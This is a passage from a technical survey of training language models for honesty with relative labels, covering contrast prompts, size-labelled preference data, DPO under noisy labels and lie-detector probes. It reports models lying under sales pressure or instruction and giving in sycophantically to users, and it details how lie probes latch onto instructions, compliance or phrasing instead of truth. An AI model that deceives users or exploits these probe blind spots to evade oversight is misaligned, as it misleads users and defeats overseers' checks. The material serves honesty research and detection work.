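In a comparison on harmlessness at 7B, DLMA won 43% of the time, RLCD won 25%, and the rest were ties. Rescoring may not explain the whole gap, because DLMA also beat a version of itself that used RLCD's reinforcement learning algorithm instead of DPO, by 42% to 15%. The trained model also beat the original model with the positive prompt, by 47% to 18%, which supports the idea that contrast can take a model beyond its best prompted behaviour.

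### Opposite prompts applied to honesty

Researchers have since used opposite prompts for honesty, but mostly to change or read a model's internal activity. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which trains lie detectors on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, keeps the rule about similar wording and asks for pairs that are "minimally different". Where a judge can check the facts, researchers tend not to rely on the prompt alone. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) prompted models for truthful and deceptive answers to questions whose facts were in the prompt, and kept only pairs that a language-model judge had verified. About 90% of the prompts yielded such a pair.

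Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured how such a contrast affects lying. They asked a model neutral questions to establish what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, and counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. To reduce lying, they recorded the model's internal activity under an honest and a dishonest prompt, took the difference, and trained a small set of extra weights to shift its ordinary activity in the honest direction. No one labelled any answers for this training. The table gives the gain in the honesty score, in percentage points.

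| Model | Training on the contrast | Adding an instruction to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.1 | 8.8 |

The training scored higher than a plain instruction on only one of the two models. The score is the share of cases without a lie, so evasive answers also raise it.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, changed a model's weights directly. They paired each of 25 simple questions with an order to answer falsely and with an order to answer truthfully. They ran the model on both sets of prompts, looked for large weights whose inputs were far more active under the orders to answer falsely, and weakened, removed or reversed those weights. On test questions where the prompt ordered the model to deceive the user, the average share of honest answers across five models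 rose from 63.0% to 84.9%. With an instruction to be honest instead of the edit, the share was 77.4%. Finding the weights required no labelled answers, but choosing the strength of the edit required questions on which the researchers could check honesty.

Further tests showed that the edit acted on obedience to instructions to say something false. Edits made with prompts that asked for a wrong answer as fiction or as an innocent mistake reduced lying by 22.2 and 18.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for prompts that asked for a lie. The edited models also became less willing to make false statements for legitimate purposes such as role-play, by 8 to 29 points on four models. The edit did not change lying in scenarios where honesty had a drawback but the model was not told to say anything false.

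An order to lie produces a wide gap in honesty between the two answers, but the resulting lies may have little in common with those an assistant tells to make a sale. Dietz's small hint towards dishonesty is closer to that situation.

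## Preferring a weak model's answers to a weaker model's

A trainer can also build pairs without any hint by giving the same question to two models of different sizes. The larger model usually answers better, so its answer is labeled as preferred without anyone reading it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train models on such pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). Like Dietz's relative label, their label depends only on how the pair was made and is wrong for some pairs. Their label concerns general quality rather than honesty, but one of their experiments is the clearest check so far of Dietz's requirement that pairs of equal answers cancel out.

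They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it would write itself. In a first trial, they took a public dataset of ranked answers, removed those written by models at about the level of Llama 3.2 3B or above, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on the rest. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, but training it to prefer them to the rejected answers raised the score to 59.0.

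### Three headings preferred to two

Geng and colleagues chose the number of bold section headings as a trait they could measure exactly. When asked to include bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B writes 5.9 of them on average. They had it answer prompts that asked for an exact number of headings and checked the counts with a program. For training, they replaced the exact number with the general request for bold sections, so both answers in a pair appeared to respond to the same neutral prompt. A trainer in the shop could likewise leave the sales hint out of the training prompt.

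| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Preferring one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The last row meets Dietz's first requirement almost exactly. Two answers with three headings each still differ in wording, but those differences don't consistently favour more or fewer headings, so their effects roughly cancel over 16,384 training examples. But the researchers measured only headings, so other features of the answers may have changed.

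Training the model to prefer three headings to two taught it to add headings but not when to stop. It went past three, and in one published example it turned nearly every word into a heading. Geng and colleagues chose the training settings on a validation set, presumably to get the most headings, so gentler training would probably overshoot less.

Nobody has run this test with lies. Overshoot would probably look different with them, because a lie rate cannot fall below zero. Once the shop's assistant had stopped lying, more training could widen the difference between preferred and rejected answers only through features that tend to accompany honesty. The assistant might confess to faults that don't matter to the customer, or hedge about whether the machine washes clothes. A trainer could prevent this by stopping earlier, but would need some measure of honesty to know when to stop.

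### A 3B model and a 1.5B model as teachers

The main experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, that had not yet had preference training. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from much stronger models and had GPT-4o rank them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the roughly 265,000 prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from small models. The table gives the trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks, its score on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and its average resistance to jailbreaks on three further tests.

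| Preference data | Average | TruthfulQA | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 46.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 52.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 54.2 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.7 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 56.1 | 79.1 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the expensive one. The 0.4-point lead means little, since the researchers reported the best of five random seeds, as Tülu 3's developers had done. The larger Qwen model averages only 57.5, so the trained model scored well above both models whose answers it learned from.

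The size label matched a GPT-4o judge's verdict on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the pairs with the judge's verdicts gave an average of 62.9. The shop's relative label would be right only 60% of the time. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by 61 percentage points for the size label but only 20 for the shop's label, so the shop would need about nine times as much data for an equally clear signal.

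The gain on TruthfulQA is not evidence of less lying, because a model can score higher by knowing more or answering more carefully. The benchmark consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and answers are scored against the truth, not against what the model represents as true.

The gain may not come from a difference in truthfulness between the teachers. Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B score 46.5 and 45.4 on TruthfulQA, about one point apart and both below the student's score, but training on their answers raised the student's score by 5.3 points. The judge's labels raised the student's score to 62.4, more than the size labels did, although the overall average was slightly lower.

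### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each question is a list x of d random numbers. A model is a direction in d-dimensional space, and it answers yes if x is within 90 degrees of that direction and no otherwise. An unknown true direction determines the correct answers in the same way. A model's accuracy then depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80% accuracy, 54 degrees gives 70%, and 72 degrees gives 60%.

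The student learns to prefer the answers of a chosen teacher to those of a worse, rejected teacher. With y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no, the update for one question is proportional to

(y_chosen − y_rejected) x.

If the teachers agree, the update is exactly zero, whether both are right or both are wrong. In this setting, Dietz's cancellation requirement holds for every pair, not just on average.

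Averaged over all questions, the update moves the student towards the chosen teacher's direction and away from the rejected teacher's. Let α be the cosine of a model's angle to the truth, which is larger for a more accurate model, and call the part of its direction at right angles to the truth its error. Training at first improves the student if

(α_chosen − α_rejected)(1 − α_student²) − α_student × s > 0,

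where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error. The first term is the useful signal, and it is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better. The second is spurious, and a large positive s means that training amplifies mistakes the student already makes.

High dimension helps because two random directions are then almost always close to perpendicular, so s is usually near zero. Geng and colleagues calculated that at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student with 80% accuracy once d exceeds 2,000.

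The improvement can be very small, however. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With further training it falls towards 57%, below both teachers, because the student's direction approaches the difference between the teachers' directions. The theorem therefore supports the claims that this training can improve the student and that it must stop in time, but it doesn't explain a six-point gain on benchmarks.

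Shared errors can remove even the small gain. If the chosen teacher's error has a correlation of 0.25 with the student's, and the rejected teacher's error is unrelated to both, the gain disappears. Any higher correlation makes the student worse from the start. If both teachers share the student's error to the same extent, it cancels out of the difference between them and does no harm.

In the shop, the assistant writes both answers and is also the student, so the chosen teacher is the student itself. The condition then requires the hint to shift the assistant's answers away from honesty. A hint that only made them erratic would teach the assistant nothing, but a sales hint should meet the condition. Lies that the assistant tells equally often with and without the hint would remain, because they don't appear in the difference between the two sets of answers.

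In one experiment that resembles this case, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2, and fine-tuning the 8B model on its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

### When the better answer makes a model worse

Geng and colleagues trained the 8B model on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models to see how much the difference in quality matters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The results improved as the difference between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

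Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse than no preference training. In both cases, the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable during training. DPO allows this because it only requires the probability of the rejected answers to fall further. Geng and colleagues suspect that the drop is particularly harmful when even the rejected answers are far better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. In the shop, 70% of the rejected answers are honest, so similar harm is conceivable, though the assistant wrote them itself and they are no better than its usual answers.

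The larger model can also be worse on a particular trait. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with a resistance of 57.6 against 71.1, and training on that pair lowered the student's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest the student learned the difference between the teachers. But Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, and the student trained on that pair also lost resistance. The researchers think the prompts, which all the datasets shared, were partly responsible.

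### Traits that come along with the label

Size labels have since become part of a widely studied open recipe. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model of that name, the developers first tried using stronger models to write the answers in their judged preference data. This did not help, probably because all the answers were so good that the pairs lacked contrast. They then combined size-labelled pairs with judged pairs chosen for contrast, and found that the two kinds improved different skills.

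Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a side effect of that recipe. They gave models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly. They then had the user object, for example by calling the answer wrong and asking the model to admit the mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training.

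Most of the increase came from the half of the data labelled by model size, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and one trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave in 0.6% of the time.

The training data contained no examples of a model giving in like this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 of those. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. But across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. The reward for the shop's lies is also the logarithm of a ratio.

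This is the most relevant result here for Dietz's proposal. A model that gives the right answer and then abandons it comes closer to lying than one that gets a TruthfulQA question wrong, although the user may have persuaded it. The reversed labels reduced that fault by about 95% even though the data contained no examples of it, so a relative label can work on a trait that nobody can find in any one answer. But the reversed labels also train the model toward the worse model's answers in every other respect. The original labels had the opposite effect, improving the model's skills but making it give in more often. A trainer who builds pairs for honesty may likewise transfer traits that nobody could find by inspecting the answers.

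Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, criticise the use of a single pair of models for every prompt. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p of the preferred answers and a share q of the rejected ones, that feature alone predicts the label with an accuracy of

1/2 + |p − q|/2.

The two-batch identity applies to a feature that is either present or absent. Suppose 90% of the shop assistant's answers fit into one sentence without the hint, and 50% do with it. Brevity then predicts the label 70% of the time, while honesty predicts it at most 60% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the difference is the same throughout the dataset. An average can also miss a difference. If the preferred model uses more bullet points for mathematics and fewer for everything else, the two differences can cancel out.

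Curci and colleagues had pairs of models write new answers to the prompts from an earlier Olmo dataset. Training a 1B Olmo model on the original data, which had answers from many models and a judge's rankings, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, but training it on answers from a single pair of models lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. For some pairs, the larger model's answer was longer more than 80% of the time. Formatting distinguished preferred from rejected answers even where length did not. On school mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only features such as bold type separated the two with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

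Geng and colleagues had reported that their pairs matched the judged data on a 7B Olmo model. The two groups used different students, teachers and training settings, and it is unclear why they disagree about how well the method works. Curci and colleagues also tried drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, which improved the average for three of four students but left it well below the judged data. They didn't test whether removing the formatting differences would restore performance. In Dietz's pairs, the same model writes both answers, which removes differences between writers but not differences in style caused by the hint. Just as Curci and colleagues used several models, a trainer could use many differently worded hints, so that no single stylistic habit tracks the label.

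A gain after training does not prove that the model learned the labelled trait. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to prefer some of a 4B model's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems over others. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Accuracy also rose, to at least 71.9%, when the preference was reversed and when both solutions in a pair were correct or both were incorrect. Pairs that are tied on one trait can therefore still affect the model, and an honesty experiment would need a control with reversed labels.

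### Preference optimisation with wrong labels

Size labels and hints both produce reversed pairs, and several groups have studied what these do to preference optimisation. *ROPO* (2024) contains a simple formula for random reversals. If training on correct labels would make the best model prefer an answer with probability P, then reversing a share η of the labels changes that probability to

P + (1 − 2P)η.

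Let η be the fraction of pairs with one honest answer and one lie in which the labels are reversed, so that the lie is marked as better. The best model would still prefer the honest answer as long as η is below one half, but with a probability closer to 50%. In the shop example, 7 of the 34 such pairs are reversed, so η is 0.21 and the probability is 79% instead of 100%.

This weakening also gives the preference a limit, which the heading experiment lacked. The labels in that experiment were never wrong, so DPO could always reduce its loss by making the preference stronger. When some pairs are reversed, too strong a preference increases the loss, so the best preference is finite. The errors in the size labels may be one reason the preference in the main experiment did not grow without limit in the same way.

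Robust DPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced, corrects for random reversals at a known rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[(1 − η) × loss for the recorded order − η × loss for the opposite order] / (1 − 2η).

At the shop's rate, the recorded order gets a weight of 1.35 and the opposite order gets −0.35. At η = 0.5, the denominator is zero and nothing can be learned. A trainer who doesn't know the lie rates won't know η. The correction could also bring the overshoot back, since it is meant to reproduce the result of training on perfect labels, which puts no finite limit on the preference.

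In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) studied ordinary DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps. They proved that a model can still rank new pairs almost without error when many labels are reversed, if the two kinds of example form tight, well-separated clusters in its internal activity. When the clusters are less distinct, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2η)², much as it does with two batches.

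A test of this on Llama 3.1 8B used two sets of statements about how an AI might behave. The first was about wanting to remove safety precautions, and the second was about being willing to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties that cannot communicate. The second set was more than three times as well separated in the model's internal activity, and accuracy on it held up at higher rates of reversal. A trainer could therefore expect relative labels for honesty to work better on a model whose internal activity clearly distinguishes its lies from its honest answers. But the guarantee covers only how the model ranks answers it is given, and doesn't limit how often the model lies in its own answers.

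Reversals that favour one kind of answer are more dangerous than random ones. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) analyses labels whose error rate depends on which answer is really better. Suppose the label is wrong 10% of the time when the longer answer is the honest one, and 40% of the time when the shorter one is. If the longer answer has only a 30% chance of being honest, the label still favours it with probability

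0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55,

so DPO would push the model towards the probable lie. The paper derives weights that restore the right preference, but they depend on the true probability that each answer is better. It suggests estimating this from the preferences of the model in training, which for honesty would mean relying on a half-trained model to recognise its own lies.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* can go further and reverse labels that look clearly wrong. In simulations with one setting, it corrected between 27% and 85% of the flipped labels, depending on how clear-cut they were, and discarded almost no correct ones. It would probably correct fewer labels where the lie reads just like an honest answer, since those cases are not clear-cut.

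## Lie probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions

Researchers who build lie detectors often use one model and one text, and change only an instruction to be honest or deceptive. This avoids the differences in style that come from comparing two models. They use these pairs to train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe is a scorer trained on relative labels, because each label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied.

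Most lie probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activations extend along it.

### One true fact under two instructions

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses the following construction by Goldowsky-Dill and others.

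1. Take one of 306 true facts, for example that the planet Pluto was reclassified as a dwarf planet in 2006.
2. Cut off the last five words, which leaves "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".
3. Insert this fragment as the model's reply to a request for a fact. Do so once under a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) describing an honest assistant, and once under one describing a deceptive assistant.
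4. Run the model on both versions and record its activations over the fragment only, because the words of the system prompt would give the label away.
5. Fit a probe that tells the two sets of activations apart.

The fragment is cut off while it could still become a true or a false statement, so the probe can't succeed by recognising a false one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which uses the same method, interprets the remaining difference as the model's intent to deceive. But the model has not lied in either version, so both lie rates are zero and a perfect lie detector could only guess which instruction the model received. A probe that separates the two versions must be using something else, perhaps an intention to lie or only a trace of the word "deceptive".

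Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which a system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. Jayabahu inserted replies that named no value, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions with an AUC of at least 0.989. On new rounds with reworded instructions, the AUC fell to between 0.66 and 0.95.

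When the model writes its own answers, some of them are lies. Jayabahu shows that the instruction then agrees with what the model did, lying or not, in a share of cases equal to

½[(1 − a) + b],

which is 60% at the shop's lie rates. In the game, a mild hint made a Qwen model lie in 55% of the relevant cases and a Gemma model in only 4%, so the two labels agreed 78% and 52% of the time. A direct order to lie produced agreement of 100% in both models. At that point, no amount of data from such pairs can reveal whether a probe detects lies or orders.

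### Performance on other lies

In Bajwa and Poesio's study, three of five probe variants had an AUC of 1.000 on facts held out from training. Bajwa and Poesio then tested the probes on two sets of scenarios from earlier work. In the first set, the honest and deceptive replies are identical, and only the situation in the system prompt makes one deceptive. The best probe reached 0.992. In the second set, the situation is the same and the replies differ, as they would if a shop's assistant sometimes lied and sometimes didn't. The best probe reached only 0.706. Model size may explain part of the drop, because Goldowsky-Dill and others had reached 0.964 on these scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, almost nine times as large as Bajwa and Poesio's.

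*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* looked for the cause of such failures by training 2,000 probes on a Gemma model. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer the probe read. With the standard wording, AUC averaged 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive answers. The highest was 0.984, on lies the model was explicitly instructed to tell, and the lowest was 0.374, worse than chance, on part of the MASK benchmark.

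One case from MASK suggests why. The prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been reacting to a mismatch between the answer and the role, which called for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

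Instructions that named a particular kind of deception worked better on some datasets. An instruction pair about lying under pressure raised the AUC on the difficult MASK set from 0.374 to 0.697. Using the best pair for each dataset gave an average AUC of 0.797, but finding those pairs requires answers already known to be honest or lies. The best single pair, chosen on 150 labelled examples, averaged 0.721.

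Trainers most want to catch lies that a model tells without being instructed to, and a detector's overall score can hide failure on them. The detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. It almost perfectly separated truthful answers from deceptive ones written under an instruction to deceive, but it barely detected deception without such an instruction. Uninstructed deception made up only 271 of 2,979 deceptive test answers from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger.

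Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found better transfer in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, and others only gave it an incentive to, as the sales hint does. A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUC of 0.918 on uninstructed deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed deception. A probe trained on uninstructed deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception. These figures count both false statements and misleading omissions as deception, though the omissions are not lies. When probes had to distinguish false statements, misleading omissions and honest answers, one trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of uninstructed false statements, compared with 93% for one trained on uninstructed deception.

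Luikham suggests that noisier labels may have helped the probes trained on deception that the model wasn't ordered to commit. A language-model judge labelled those answers and made some mistakes, while the other answers were labelled only by the instruction given. When labels match the instructions perfectly, a probe can fit them by detecting the instruction instead of the lie. If this explanation is right, a sales hint that only sometimes leads to a lie has an advantage over an order to lie, despite its smaller gap.

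### Pushing along the direction

If a probe's direction captures lying itself, adding it to the model's activations should make the model lie more. Bajwa and Poesio tried this, scaling each direction so that adding one unit moved the average honest example onto the average deceptive one. When they asked the model whether a transcript was deceptive, adding some directions made it more likely to answer yes. But the effect was much smaller when the model wrote its own replies in the two sets of scenarios, where a judge's rating of their deceptiveness moved by at most 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

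Luikham's larger model behaved differently. Pushing against the direction from ordered deception turned 97% of the unordered fabrications into answers the judge rated honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect unordered deception. Contrasting instructions can therefore yield a direction that influences lying even if it detects lies poorly. This may be why similar training in the MASK study made models somewhat more honest.

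### A stress test with role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined what existing probes respond to besides lying. They had three models answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They checked the 8,916 answers by hand and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said. Some of these answers may not be lies under the definition used elsewhere in this report, because a role can change what a model represents as true.

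In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, the true and the false answer both follow the role-play prompt. Three further tests set truth against another feature:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees many rounds of a game that awards points for false answers, after which a false answer is the more probable continuation.
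- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the two possible answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for five earlier probes and, in the last row, a new one.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
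|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts, cut short, under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers under honest and deceptive instructions, then "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Role-play with an incentive to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
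| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True and false statements, plus control examples | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both probes in the first two rows were trained on contrasting instructions, and both scored below chance when the true and false answers shared a prompt. The inserted text did not cause these low scores, since the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt instead.

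All five earlier probes did badly on compliance, where they ranked the false but correctly formatted answer as the more honest one. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that this happens because developers train models to be honest. A dishonest answer is then usually also a violation of what the model has learned to do, and a probe can detect the violation instead of the dishonesty. On the two Gemma models, however, a few earlier probes passed the compliance test.

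A probe can also respond to a reply's wording rather than to whether it is a lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Almost all the lies in their data were denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916 without using the activations. They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Directions built by contrasting deceptive with honest role-play did no better than random directions on these replies.

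### Why training can prefer a phrase to honesty

These failures follow from how training uses a relative label. Suppose the shop's sales hint also raises the share of the assistant's answers that include "great choice" from 5% to 40%, whether or not the assistant is lying. A scorer has to predict from a single answer which input produced it.

Jayabahu's formula gives a perfect lie detector an accuracy of 60%. A scorer that only looks for "great choice" is right for 95% of the honest-leaning answers and 40% of the lie-leaning ones, or 67.5% on average. Between these two rules, training will favor the one that looks for the phrase.

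A flexible scorer will use both features and reach 72%, but honesty will affect its scores less than the phrase "great choice" will. Under the standard formula for comparisons, being honest adds 1.35 points and avoiding the phrase adds 2.54. An honest answer that contains the phrase therefore scores −1.83 and a lie without it scores −0.64, so this scorer would favour the lie if used as a reward.

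The two-batch assumption is that honest answers look alike with and without the hint. The phrase violates it because 40% of honest answers contain the phrase in one batch and only 5% do in the other. The assumption is harder to satisfy when a probe reads activations instead of text, because activations also carry traces of the prompt, so the probe's inputs can differ even when two replies are identical.

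### Features more prominent than truth

The same weakness affects methods that use no labels at all. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an early attempt to find what a model knows from its activations alone. It turns each question into two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂, and training minimises

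(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

averaged over many questions. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second pushes the smaller one towards zero. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does any other property that holds for exactly one version of each pair.

The most obvious such property is which version ends in "Yes", and the method removes it by subtracting each version's average activations. But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. For example, it could be whether a character in the prompt agrees with the answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove more of these features by first sorting the pairs into clusters.

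Contrast-consistent search also does not determine which end of its direction means "true". Dietz's relative label could determine this, since it marks which batch contains more lies, but it would not turn a direction that tracks agreement into one that tracks truth.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods that need no truth labels for the task. Some were probes, and others used prompts with worked examples that the model had labelled itself. In one test, a Llama model had to pick out correct solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense.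 The researchers think that a feature reduces accuracy more when it is more prominent to the model.

They also used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, nearly all the methods' answers matched the political leaning labels better than the correctness labels. Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, only partly helped.

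Rare lies would also cause a problem. In a test on harmful computer commands, at least 99% of the training examples were harmless. The only method to exceed an AUC of 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled examples of an easier task, which reached 0.87 on a large model. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels to check against.

### Control examples, matched wording and varied hints

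Adding control examples made the largest difference in the stress test. The new probe was trained on true and false statements, like the one in the fifth row of the table, and on questions paired with instructions to answer wrongly. For example, a system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "Yes" as honest. The false reply, "No", follows the instruction and has a probability of over 99%, so neither obedience nor likelihood can serve as a proxy for truth.

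These control examples raised the AUC on the compliance test from 0.11 to 1.00, which is unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed them to remove this confusion. The results on role-play are better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play. When both answers were given under the same role-play prompt, the probe's AUC on the newest Gemma model was 0.99 with the control examples and 0.22 without them.

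Jayabahu got a similar improvement with a model rewarded for telling allies the secret value and giving rivals the wrong one. A probe trained only on conversations with allies, where the true answer and the rewarded answer are the same, had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Adding labelled rival conversations raised it to 1.000, though this also doubled the training data. Both remedies rely on questions whose answers the experimenter knows.

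A trainer with only relative labels could use controls in which the hint changes but the assistant's honesty stays the same. For example, if some of the shop's machines have no faults, the assistant has nothing to hide about them. It presumably tells the truth about these machines with or without the sales hint, but the hint still makes it say "great choice" more often.

| Scorer | Difference between batches, faulty machines | Difference between batches, sound machines | Remainder |
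|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the phrase | 35 points | 35 points | 0 |
| Detects lies | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |

If training maximises the remainder, the phrase gets no reward, but only if the hint changes the assistant's style equally for both kinds of machine. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) offers a related remedy for reward models by adding pairs labelled as ties. For instance, it places two answers under an unrelated question, so that the model learns not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant. The trainer could likewise label the pairs about sound machines as ties.

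Another option is to match the wording, so style cannot differ. Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denial of knowledge after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. However, the questions still differed, and a classifier that read only their text could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

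Varied hints also help somewhat. Suppose the trainer uses ten differently worded hints, each encouraging a different phrase as strongly as the first hint encouraged "great choice". A rule based on any single phrase is then right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for honesty. But a flexible scorer can learn all ten phrases and be right 61% of the time. With twenty hints, the flexible scorer's accuracy falls to 57%. The trainer should also keep some hints out of training and use them for testing, because a scorer that relies on particular phrases will do worse on hints it has not seen.

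Larger and more varied datasets may solve part of the problem. In *Telling FIBS*, probes trained to detect known falsehoods kept getting better at detecting sabotage as the training data grew to 153,000 examples. Some also recognised politically motivated falsehoods with an AUC of 0.98. But these probes learned from known falsehoods, and adding more pairs with the same shortcut would not have the same effect.

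The research group EleutherAI, which took part in a lie-detection competition in July 2026, recommends several narrow probes instead of a general one. Each of the five linear probes it re-examined afterwards ranked lies and honest answers the wrong way round on at least one dataset. For its final entry, it trained a probe on models instructed to lie, comparing cases where they lied with cases where they stayed honest. Because the instruction is the same in both cases, the probe can't use it to tell them apart, but training requires knowing which answers were lies.

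A probe that passes tests for known shortcuts can still rely on another one. On the newest Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 in the tests of likelihood, persona belief and compliance. But it scored 0.17 when the true and false answers shared a role-play prompt, and von Klinski and colleagues could not identify the feature responsible.

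## A lie detector used to label training data

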